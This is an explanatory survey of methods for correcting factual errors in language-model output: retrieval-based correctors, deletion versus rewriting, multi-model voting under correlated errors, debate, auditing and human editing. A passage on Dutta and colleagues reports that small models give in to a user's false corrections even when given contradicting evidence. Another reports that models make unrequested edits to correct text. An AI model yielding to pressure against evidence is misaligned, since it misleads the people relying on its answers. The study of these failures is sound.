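RAC (Li and Flanigan, 2025) splits the draft into claims and corrects each one using the documents retrieved for it. FactCorrector (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) pools the evidence, so a passage found for one claim can count for or against another. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and passages from reliable sources start at 99%. A model judges which passages support or contradict which claims, and which passages conflict with each other. The program uses these judgments to calculate a new probability for every claim. Claims below 50% count as false, and those still at 50% count as unverified. A model then rewrites the draft using a list of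 the false and unverified claims, along with the passages that contradict the false ones. The program keeps the new version only if a fresh assessment finds a higher share of true claims, and repeats the process until the text reaches a set target or stops improving.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum. Their full collection of such answers is half human writing and half model output with deliberate errors. The share of supported claims rose by an average of 21 percentage points with FactCorrector and 16 with RAC. It rose by 17 points when a model rewrote the answer from memory, perhaps because its training data included similar Reddit threads.

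The scores come from the same assessor that FactCorrector uses to choose which revisions to keep, so they are probably too favourable. They also depend heavily on which model is used as the assessor. Across four models, the initial share of claims rated as supported in these answers ranged from 62% to 78%.

A human check of 30 answers is more informative. On average, the answers contained 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones, so in a typical answer it fixed about 1.6 false claims and lost about 1.2 true ones. Some of the lost claims may have been dropped from the text rather than made false. If all of them had become false, FactCorrector would reduce falsehood only in answers where more than 29% of the claims were false to begin with, which is not far below the 34% in these answers.

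FactCorrector also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every claim with every passage. A draft with 20 claims and three passages for each claim needs 1,200 comparisons per round (20 claims × 60 passages). The researchers trained a small model to write the correction in a single step. This model achieved between 22% and 93% of FactCorrector's gain on the Reddit answers, depending on which model did the scoring.

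### Finding an error and fixing it

A program can fail to correct an error by missing it or by repairing it badly. Repair seems to be easier than detection, at least for simple errors. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese professional writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Some were mistakes of spelling, grammar or punctuation, and others were wrong names, dates or amounts. When GLM-4.7, a large Chinese model, could search, it located 70.0% of all the errors and corrected 68.9% exactly as the answer key required, so it fixed nearly every error it found. Most of these errors affected only a word or a number, so they were probably easier to repair than a misleading argument would be.

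Both models corrected many more factual errors with search than from memory. In paragraphs whose only errors were factual, GLM-4.7 corrected 38.1% of the errors from memory and 77.7% with search. Kimi-K2.5 corrected 30.8% from memory and 68.5% with search.

Errors were harder to find when one hid another. In one medical draft, the symptoms pointed to vaginitis but the diagnosis given was a misspelled "urethritis". Models often fixed the spelling and left the wrong diagnosis. Kai and colleagues got better results overall from correcting language and facts together than from correcting the language first and the facts afterwards. With two rounds, the models made more unnecessary changes, and the first round sometimes altered wording that the second had to match.

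### Deleting or rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways of repairing answers from RAGTruth, the collection in which annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text. A detector flagged 916 answers, which contained 7,926 claims. A model then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and the estimate was below 50% for 3,014 of them.

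The researchers repaired these claims in three ways. The first was to delete them all. The second was to substitute a sentence from the source where a suitable one existed, and delete the rest. The third was to have a model rewrite each claim, with substitution and then deletion as fallbacks. Three other models judged whether each answer still contained anything unsupported:

| | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
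|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Fall in flawed answers, judged by Qwen 2.5 | 39.2 points | 31.7 points | 28.4 points |
| Judged by Llama 3.1 | 26.1 points | 22.3 points | 20.9 points |
| Judged by Gemma 2 | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

Deletion left the fewest flawed answers but kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. One claim said that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the rewrite kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

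Even under the third method, the program deleted 1,642 of the failed claims, more than half. It accepted a rewrite for 913 and a source sentence for 459. One reason for the deletions was a safeguard that rejected any rewrite containing a name, number or date that the source lacked.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the judges were so strict. Annotators found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 answers, but Qwen accepted only 25.6% of these as clean and Gemma only 2.3%. Gemma's figure of 1.5 points is therefore weak evidence of how well rewriting works. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, which is stronger evidence, but this could partly reflect length, since a strict judge has less to flag in a shorter answer.

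The effect of deleting flagged claims can be calculated from the annotators' marks, without relying on the judges. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the marked text, and 1,206 of these (17.4%) overlapped an error. The checking model had flagged 1,035 of those 1,206, along with 1,549 claims that the annotators had left unmarked. Deleting every flagged claim would leave 4,337 claims and reduce the unsupported share from 17.4% to 3.9%, but it would remove about three sound claims for every two unsupported ones.

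The program could avoid much of this loss by deleting only claims with less than a 10% probability of support. It would then keep 451 more sound claims and 83 more unsupported ones, and 5.2% of the remaining claims would be unsupported. That would probably be better for a travel guide, but the stricter threshold may be worth the loss for a leaflet on drug doses, provided that someone checks what is missing.

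Nobody asked readers which versions they preferred, and the amount of text kept doesn't reliably measure quality. In one restaurant review, substitution replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence from the source about the menu. The new sentence was true and about as long as the old one, but it didn't describe the ambiance.

### Edits to text that was already right

A program over-corrects when it changes correct text, and the corruption rate *γ* counts the cases where the change makes a correct claim wrong. Mulakkayala and colleagues' program edited 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found no errors. Some of these edits may have fixed problems the annotators missed, but most were probably unnecessary, because the checking model raised many false alarms.

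Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured over-correction more directly with 100 true claims, each paired with passages for and against it. An ideal corrector would have left every claim alone. FactCorrector changed the meaning of 13, 22 or 40 claims depending on the model it used, and RAC changed 13, 27 or 23 with the same models. Rewriting from memory, which had seemed about as good as RAC on the Reddit answers, changed between 70 and 83. These rates are probably higher than usual, because most true claims have fewer passages contradicting them. Still, a method that seems to work well on drafts full of errors can wrongly change many claims in accurate ones.

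FactCorrector barely improved answers about history that were already about 89% accurate or better. RAC made them slightly more accurate with two models and slightly less accurate with two others. FactCorrector discards any revision that doesn't improve the score, which helps keep it from making good answers worse, but this depends on how reliable the assessor is.

Kai and colleagues compared how many edits models made to error-free paragraphs under three methods. In the first, the models had no search. In the second, they searched and then corrected everything in one pass. In the third, they listed the places that needed checking, then worked through the list, searching as needed.

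| Edits per 100 characters of error-free text | No search | Search, one pass | Search, planned edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

At DeepSeek's one-pass rate, a paragraph of the collection's average length, 466 characters, would receive about five edits when it needed none. Planning cut DeepSeek's unnecessary edits by 64% and GLM's by 65%, but Kimi's by only 10% and Qwen's by 9%. The counts include changes of wording as well as of fact. The models were instructed to change only clear errors, but they often justified their edits by calling the new version "more formal" or "more standard".

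Listing the edits first may be only part of the explanation, because the third method also let models search several times and rejected any edit whose place in the text was ambiguous. In one case, a model using this method found conflicting search results about a government statistic. It searched again, identified the outdated source and left the original figure unchanged.

Planning also made some models correct fewer errors. In paragraphs with only factual errors, GLM's correction rate fell from 77.7% to 66.7% and Qwen's from 70.5% to 56.5%, while DeepSeek's rose slightly. Anyone choosing between these methods should therefore test them on both clean text and text with errors, because a model can avoid unnecessary edits just by editing less.

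### True and false corrections

In all these systems, one step marks a claim as wrong and another changes it. If the claim was actually right, the rewriting model could in principle detect the error, since its input usually includes the evidence. Whether it does depends on how well it can tell a true correction from a false one.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this in conversation. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a particular false answer until the model accepted it, which produced 115 cases across three models. From each case, they continued the conversation with different corrections.

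The models gave the right answer in 108 of the 115 cases when the correction was true but came without evidence, and in only 24 when it was false but came with a verified passage that contradicted it. Whether the model had given in beforehand made little difference. In a separate set of 115 cases that started from a right answer, only 22 answers were still right after a false correction with true evidence.

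The evidence had some effect. By a looser automatic count, which considered only the content of the answers, the models were right in 7 cases after a false correction alone and in 33 when the true passage came with it. But in most cases the models followed the correction regardless of the passage.

That is a serious problem for a checking program with many false alarms. Mulakkayala and colleagues' checking model flagged 27% of the claims that annotators had left unmarked. A rewriting model that is told such a claim is wrong may change it even with the supporting passage in its input. But an editing instruction differs from pressure by an insistent user, and nobody has repeated this experiment inside an editing program.

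The models were also small, with 3 billion parameters for Llama 3.2, 4 billion for Qwen 3.5 and 8 billion for a DeepSeek-R1 model. They ran in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning turned off. When the models had the evidence, DeepSeek resisted the false correction in 12 of its 18 cases by the looser count, compared with 10 of 45 for Qwen and 11 of 52 for Llama.

Dutta and colleagues didn't run this test on larger models, but they measured how often six of them gave up a right answer under pressure. The six did so on 4% to 22% of the questions they had initially answered correctly, compared with 52% to 96% for the eight small models in the main study. The questions weren't all the same, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that larger models would also handle false corrections better.

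Making a model ignore corrections is not a solution, because it then ignores true ones too. When a model had changed its answer, the researchers had it answer the question again in two new conversations, without seeing the correction or the evidence, and abstain unless the two answers agreed. Across Qwen and Llama, this removed the last 2 false answers out of 200 in one test. In another test, where the corrections were true, right answers fell from 163 out of 200 to none.

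The rule failed because it discarded the evidence along with the claim. A checking program could give the rewriting model the passage without the verdict, and have it summarize the passage's evidence on the question before it sees the draft. RARR's comparison step is similar, because PaLM must state the answer the evidence implies before it judges whether the draft disagrees. When Gao and colleagues removed that step, so that every passage led to an edit, RARR changed more of the text, and its revisions of factual answers were less well supported.

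## Voting across several models

The other models can outvote a right answer as well as a wrong one, so voting has both a correction rate *c* and a corruption rate *γ*.

### From five answers to one

Say a quiz publisher wants to check who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and its program asks five models. Each gets the question in a new conversation, without the others' answers. Some models would copy answers they could see, and a copied answer adds a vote but no evidence. The replies are "Marie Curie", "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", "Marie Curie, in 1903", "Irène Joliot-Curie" and "I don't know".

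The program then groups the replies that mean the same thing. Three of them name Marie Curie, and one names her daughter, who won in 1935. The program accepts an answer only if it reaches a quorum, the minimum number of votes set by the publisher. If the quorum is three, Marie Curie's three votes out of five are enough. If no answer reaches the quorum, the program abstains or refers the question to a person. The quorum should be a share of all the models asked, including those that abstain, since otherwise one model could settle a question on which the other four had abstained.

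A quorum works best on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Models that don't know a birthday tend to guess, and random guesses rarely match. Three of five random dates would match less than once in 10,000 questions, so the program would almost always abstain rather than give a false answer.

### Answers in free text

On a multiple-choice question, the program only has to compare letters. With free text, it has to decide which replies give the same answer. Exact matching would count the three replies that name Marie Curie as three different answers, while matching by embeddings might group them with a reply that names her daughter. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes an arithmetic problem that two small models answered with nearly identical reasoning but different final numbers, because one of them made a mistake. A program that grouped these replies by overall similarity would count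 the right answer and the wrong one as two votes for the same answer.

It is safer to extract the final answer and compare only that, or to have a model judge whether two replies imply each other. Some replies, such as "Curie" alone, will still be ambiguous. The vote also covers only what the replies have in common. Only one model mentioned 1903, so the publisher has three votes for the name and one for the date.

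The program can't count matching answers when the texts are long, because five models will write five different biographies. It can instead split one draft into claims and ask each model whether each claim is true. These votes are easy to count, but a vote against a claim doesn't supply the correct version.

Nearly all the experiments on voting use multiple-choice questions, which are easier for models than questions that require a written answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models both kinds of question. The best model chose the right option 90.5% of the time. On the written questions, no model averaged above 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. Results from multiple-choice voting may therefore be a poor guide to how well voting works on written answers.

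### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. If each of *n* voters is wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others, then for an odd *n* and a yes/no question

majority error = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *ε*ᵏ(1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the *k* voters who are wrong. For three voters this is 3*ε*²(1 − *ε*) + *ε*³. With *ε* at 20%, the first term is 9.6% (exactly two voters wrong) and the last is 0.8% (all three wrong), so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Five voters bring the error down to 5.8% and nine to 2.0%, and it approaches zero as the number grows.

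The theorem also implies that voting increases errors when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each voter is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding more voters raises the error rate further.

On questions with many possible answers, independent voters can do even better, because wrong votes may go to different answers. If three voters each err 20% of the time and no two ever give the same wrong answer, a quorum of two prevents all false answers. The program abstains on the 10.4% of questions that at least two voters get wrong.

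### The floor under shared errors

The assumption of independence fails for language models, which tend to find the same questions hard. A one-factor Gaussian model, also common in finance, shows how much this matters. It gives voter *i* a score on each question:

score of *i* = √*ρ* · *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *eᵢ*

All voters share *W*, while *eᵢ* is specific to one voter. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution. A voter is wrong when its score falls below the cutoff Φ⁻¹(*ε*), which makes the error rate *ε*. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 20%, the cutoff is −0.84.

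As the number of voters grows, their individual parts average out, but *W* is the same for everyone and does not. More than half of a very large committee is wrong exactly when √*ρ* · *W* is below the cutoff. The error of an unlimited committee is therefore

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*ε*) / √*ρ*)

With *ε* = 0.20 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is Φ(−0.84/0.71) = Φ(−1.19), or 11.7%. An unlimited committee of such voters does worse than three independent ones:

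| Voters | Majority error, independent | Majority error, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11.7% |

The *ρ* in the formula is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between the voters' scores. The correlation between their errors is lower. With *ε* = 0.20 and *ρ* = 0.5, two voters are both wrong on 8.7% of questions, compared with 4% if they were independent, and the ordinary correlation between their errors is about 0.29. Using 0.29 in the formula would give a floor of about 6%, half the true value.

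Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that when all the voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, no way of combining their votes can bring the error rate below this floor. They also tested the Gaussian assumption on 12 models answering medical questions. After they fitted it to the models' error rates and to how often each pair was wrong together, it closely reproduced how often three, five or nine models were wrong on the same question.

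Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the latent correlation for 28 models on four yes/no tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking arithmetic solutions, reviewing programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. The correlation between open-weight models of different families averaged about 0.58 when the right verdict was yes and 0.60 when it was no. At 0.6, the floor for voters who err 20% of the time is 13.9%. The correlation varied widely between pairs, and over most of the observed range, the floor for such voters would be between about 4% and 18%.

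### When most voters share a misconception

An average correlation hides the worst cases, which are the questions most models get wrong. Suppose five models answer 1,000 yes/no questions. On 900 of them, each model errs independently 10% of the time. The other 100 involve a popular misconception, and each model gives the false answer 80% of the time.

| | 900 ordinary questions | 100 with a misconception | All 1,000 |
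|---|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Majority of five wrong | 8 | 94 | 102 |
| All five wrong | 0 | 33 | 33 |

The vote removes nearly all the scattered errors, but it makes the misconceptions more common. It corrects about 87 of any one model's 170 wrong answers (*c* = 51%) and corrupts about 19 of its 830 right ones (*γ* = 2.3%). In sixteen of those 19 cases, the model had avoided the misconception but the others outvoted it.

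Requiring more models to agree gives less protection than it seems to. The five models give a unanimous answer on 564 questions, and that answer is wrong on 33 of them, or about 6%. Five models with the same average error rate but independent errors would agree on a wrong answer only once in 7,000 questions.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* reports a case in which a plain vote would have chosen a myth. When the researchers asked about vaccine side effects, most of their models confidently repeated a well-known myth in similar words, and only two gave a cautious answer that referred to the evidence. False birthdays fail to reach the quorum because they scatter across different dates, but a myth gathers votes because many models repeat it.

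### How often models make the same mistake

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong in a few of these cases, but the models often agreed far more than chance would produce.

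*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two Llama models, which are obviously related, did so 97% of the time. The pattern also appeared in a Google model and one from the company Writer, though neither company had announced any connection between the models. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and they gave the same answer on 99.9% of those.

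More accurate models also made more closely correlated errors. This may be partly because strong models have already learned the easy material, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard questions. Voting therefore helps less as models improve, because there are fewer errors to remove and the models share more of them.

It is less clear whether choosing models from different companies helps. In Turkmen and colleagues' medical test, the latent correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models in different families. But Li and Hai could not show that family made a difference on false items once they had accounted for how capable the models were. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models from different companies may therefore make the same mistakes, so it is better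 to measure how often two models are wrong together.

### Why models share errors

Every model gets some questions wrong because they all lack the necessary information. Among the hardest questions in the Colombian test were two about a government resolution that nobody had given the models, and one about a 2024 ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe was issued after the models were trained. Adding more models to the vote can't supply this information, but retrieval can. Other shared errors came from the form of the question. The models tended to avoid options such as "both" and "none of the above" in favour of a concrete answer that sounded plausible.

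Models also learn the same falsehoods from the same text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which falsehoods training tends to remove. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability a model assigned to the right solution with the total it assigned to all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would assign the right solution a probability of 50%.

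When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59.0% of the time. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, models of every size tested gave the right solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time. Krestnikov attributes the results below 50% to differences in length. So training favoured the truth over random mistakes, at least at that size, but not over a consistent falsehood.

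In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the right solution's share fell from about 55% to 43% when the choice of error followed a pattern the model could learn. The results are limited because even these models are tiny compared with current chatbots, most of the text was mathematical, and one consistent false rule of a different design lost to the truth. Krestnikov also withdrew his original explanation that models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress.

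Still, the finding is consistent with the earlier description of imitative falsehoods. A model is more likely to learn a popular myth, which is repeated in the same form on thousands of pages, than a typing error that appears in only one document.

### Asking one model several times

Self-consistency takes a vote among several answers from the same model and keeps the most common one. The answers can differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. This is not external correction, since every answer comes from the same model. It can reduce occasional errors but cannot correct a falsehood that the model has learned.

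Voting works well on problems with several steps, where each attempt can go wrong in a different place. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised a small model's accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on school arithmetic and from 61.6% to 68.3% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

Li and Hai found almost no benefit from sampling the same model three times. The typical latent correlation between its verdicts was 1.00, and a majority vote of the three was hardly better than a single verdict. Their models could only approve or reject, which may have left little room for the attempts to differ. Repeated sampling therefore seems useful for calculations, but when a model has learned a fact wrongly, another model is a better source of votes.

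### Whether a vote beats the best model

A team that can query several models could instead use only the best one. In the Colombian test, a vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the 305 multiple-choice questions, clearly better than the average model's 74.6% or so. But four of the 15 did better alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90.5%. If 15 models with the same average accuracy made independent errors, their vote would be wrong on about 2% of yes/no questions. The actual vote was wrong on 15.7% of the multiple-choice questions, and when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

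At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively knew the answers but that no way of combining votes could recover them without an answer key. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is poor evidence of knowledge. The researchers also report only an equal-weight vote, which counts the weakest models as much as the strongest, so their result doesn't rule out other ways of combining votes.

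*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) avoided that problem by drawing its voters from the five best of 16 small models. The models judged whether a solution was right with the reference answer in view, so the results concern checking, not answering from memory. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible three-judge juries, the best was right 89.61% of the time and the worst 88.82%. The best jury's advantage of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of either figure, about 0.12 points, and a jury costs three times as much to run.

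### Choosing and weighting the voters

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best committee of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, adding a weaker model that fails on different questions can help more than adding a stronger one that repeats the committee's mistakes. The paper's selection method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the truth beyond what the chosen models already provide. Estimating this requires a set of questions with known answers.

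On the medical questions, the selection method chose two OpenAI models, then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This committee was wrong on 16.3% of the questions, compared with 17.0% for a committee of the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. The gain is small, and the best model alone was wrong on about 16.9%. A method that put more weight on variety did worse, erring on around 17.3%, because it included models that were right only two-thirds of the time.

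Adding more models eventually increased the error rate. Turkmen and colleagues combined the models' votes by looking up how often each pattern of votes had occurred with a true statement in their labelled questions. With 13 models there are 8,192 possible patterns, so many were rare or had never occurred. On MMLU, all 13 together were wrong on about 17.1% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on 15.0%.

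A program can give weak models less weight instead of leaving them out. For independent voters on a yes/no question, the best weight for a voter that is right with probability *π* is log(*π*/(1 − *π*)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better model can outvote five of the weaker ones.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimated such weights without an answer key. Their program guesses the right answers from the votes, rates each model by how often it gave those answers, and counts the votes again with the new weights. It repeats this until the ratings stop changing. They used nine small models and 1,560 questions on school science, arithmetic, everyday situations and academic subjects. They also varied how much each model contributed:

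| Each model contributes | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Its most common answer out of eight | 63.1% | 74.7% |
| The shares of all its eight answers | 71.4% | 76.9% |

The best single model was right on 75.0% of questions, and a plain vote scored 12 points lower because weak models outvoted the best one. Using the shares of all eight answers from each model helped because a five-to-three split carries more information than the most frequent answer alone. Weights learned from an answer key gave 76.2%, no better than weights learned from the votes.

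Weighting helped most when the right answer was among those given but was not the single most popular one. The plain vote got 6.2% of those questions right, and the weighted vote got 55.5%. But when the right answer was the most popular, the weighted vote got 4.3% of the questions wrong.

Even so, the jury beat the best model by only 1.6 points (95% interval about 0 to 3.1) when that model also got eight attempts at the arithmetic problems. Most of the gain came from arithmetic, where the best model overall was weak and a smaller one was strong. Sending arithmetic questions to the smaller model might have achieved some of the gain with less computation.

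The method also assumes that models err independently, but Rozza and colleagues found that theirs agreed on wrong answers more often than independent errors would produce. Allowing for shared errors in the calculation slightly lowered accuracy. The program also became very overconfident, giving its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1% when 76.9% were right. A publisher who set it to abstain below 90% would therefore get very few abstentions. If a misconception dominates, the models that repeat it will also earn higher ratings because they agree with one another.

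### How many votes to require

A simple majority treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose five models check claims, and each approves 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The table shows the results when their errors are independent and, for false claims, when the latent correlation is 0.5:

| Approvals required | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims accepted, *ρ* = 0.5 |
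|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.0% | 0.03% | 2.4% |

Requiring three approvals works best if true and false claims are equally common, the models' errors are independent, and accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one. If accepting a false claim is ten times as bad, as it might be in a leaflet on drug doses, requiring four works best. If the models share errors, more false claims are accepted at every threshold. The relative increase is largest when approval must be unanimous, at about 75-fold.

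Li and Hai tested ways of choosing a voting threshold on 174,384 votes. They used half of the items to estimate the models' error rates and the correlations between their errors, chose a threshold for each committee, and measured the loss from its mistakes on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by the loss from each mistake reduced this to 52.50 when they assumed independent errors, and to 50.77 when they accounted for the correlations.

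So most of the gain came from deciding which mistakes were worse, which a team can do without measuring correlations. The correlations still changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. They can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence than a narrower vote. This can happen when models err together more on false claims than on true ones, because the approval may come from an error they all share.

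### Debate and auditing

In a debate, models read one another's answers, criticize them and revise their own before the final vote. A model with good evidence might persuade the others. But debate also removes the independence that made the votes useful, since one model's confident mistake can spread to the others.

Studies disagree on whether debate between models helps. Laddha and colleagues had three model judges give separate verdicts, then criticize and revise them for up to five rounds. In every arrangement, the debate was less accurate than its strongest member alone. The smallest loss was 0.7 points, for three copies of one model, while the best debate between different models lost 3.3 points. They suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can displace a right one. They also cite earlier studies in which debate made answers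 more factual or improved the grading of open-ended work.

Yang, Li and colleagues found that debate followed by a vote scored higher than self-consistency on school arithmetic (83.5% against 80.8%) but slightly lower on MMLU (67.6% against 68.3%). MMLU is the closer of the two to a test of factual questions, and the MMLU result does not support the idea that debate corrects false facts.

AgentAuditor compares the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. It breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that match, producing a tree that branches wherever their reasoning differs. At each branching point, another model receives the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and picks the branch with the better reasoning. In one problem about pizzas, the majority's answer was wrong. AgentAuditor picked the right one, rejecting a branch that mixed up quantities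 for different sizes and another that added a person the problem didn't mention.

Across four ways of organizing the models and four benchmarks, auditing was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. Yang and colleagues also separated the questions by whether the majority was right:

| School arithmetic | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
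| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model that reads all the solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor loses 2.7% of the answers that a vote would get right and recovers 65.4% of those that only a minority had right. By the break-even rule, it therefore beats the vote if the minority is right in more than about 4% of these cases. The model that reads all the solutions would beat the vote only if the minority were right in more than about 61% of cases, so a vote is nearly always better than that model.

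The researchers trained the auditor on problems with known answers to stop it from following the majority. They used small models, and the gain on school arithmetic shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points with the strongest of them, which made few errors to fix. Auditing also works only if at least one answer is right and there is some reasoning to inspect. If four models give one birthday and a fifth gives another, there are no steps to compare, and someone has to look the date up.

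## Editing by people

When a model's answers disagree about a birthday, a person can settle the question by checking a birth register. Someone editing a single draft must first suspect that the date is wrong, without a conflicting answer to alert them.

### From a doubtful claim to a corrected one

The travel guide's paragraph on the Eiffel Tower put it on the right bank of the Seine and said that the Empire State Building overtook it in height. An editor who knows Paris will probably notice that "right bank" is wrong. She may miss the error about the Empire State Building, because it is famous for its height and the sentence sounds familiar. Once she doubts a claim, she has to look it up, decide whether the draft or the source is right, and, if the draft is wrong, rewrite the sentence without introducing other errors. She also has to leave true claims alone, including surprising ones.

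An editor's correction rate *c* is the share of false claims she notices multiplied by the share of those that she fixes. If she notices 60% and fixes 90% of them, *c* is 54%. Fixing every false claim she notices would raise *c* only to 60%, so she has much more to gain from noticing more of them. Her corruption rate *γ* comes from true claims that she makes false because she misremembers a fact, trusts an inaccurate page or alters the meaning while improving the style.

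Whoever hires an editor can influence how reliably she corrects errors. A specialist will usually notice more than a generalist, but she costs more and may rely on memory where a generalist would look things up. Giving the editor the passages a draft is based on saves searching, although a passage can contain the same mistake as the draft. If she reads only the claims that a program has flagged, she will never see the errors it missed. Her deadline limits how many claims she can look up. A second editor can read the whole text again or check only the first editor's changes.

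### How a good editor can make a draft worse

Suppose an editor checks two drafts that each contain 1,000 claims. In the first, 100 claims are false, and she notices 60% of them. In the second, 20 are false, and she notices 40% because she rarely finds errors and so reads less suspiciously. In both drafts, she fixes 90% of the false claims she notices and makes 1% of the true ones false.

| | First draft | Second draft |
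|---|---|---|
| False claims before editing | 100 | 20 |
| Noticed | 60 | 8 |
| Fixed | 54 | 7.2 |
| Left in the text | 46 | 12.8 |
| True claims spoiled | 9 | 9.8 |
| False claims after editing | 55 | 22.6 |

She nearly halves the errors in the first draft but leaves the second with two or three more than it had. By the break-even rule, with *c* at 36% and *γ* at 1%, she helps only if more than 2.7% of the claims are false. If she had still noticed 60% of the errors in the second draft, 19 false claims would have remained, so she would have helped slightly.

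A second editor with the same rates who read the whole second draft would leave about 24 false claims. Checking only the 18 or so claims that the first editor changed would be quicker and better. If she restored all the spoiled ones, about 13 false claims would remain.

The editor could instead look up every claim, including those that don't seem doubtful. At two minutes each, this would take 33 hours per draft, or 20 minutes for each false claim in the first draft and 100 minutes for each one in the second.

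### Checking answers with and without sources

Ordinary readers are poor at spotting small falsehoods, and sources help them only somewhat. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 American adults rated the accuracy of model answers from 1 to 5. Each person saw nine answers to general questions, three of them true, three with a minor falsehood and three with a major one. One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run the search themselves.

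| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehoods | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehoods | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated minor falsehoods only 0.32 points below true answers. The gap grew to 0.62 points when they were given search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Even then, they rated minor falsehoods well above the midpoint of the scale on average, although about 90% of the search results contained a correct answer. Many readers evidently had the evidence on their screens but didn't use it to reject the answer. They earned $3 for the task and had nothing at stake, so a paid editor should do better. Readers only rated the answers and didn't decide whether to change a text, so we can't derive a value for *c* from these results.

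People also trusted true answers more when they searched for themselves, but not when they were given results. This could affect *γ*, since an editor who has confirmed a claim has less reason to change it.

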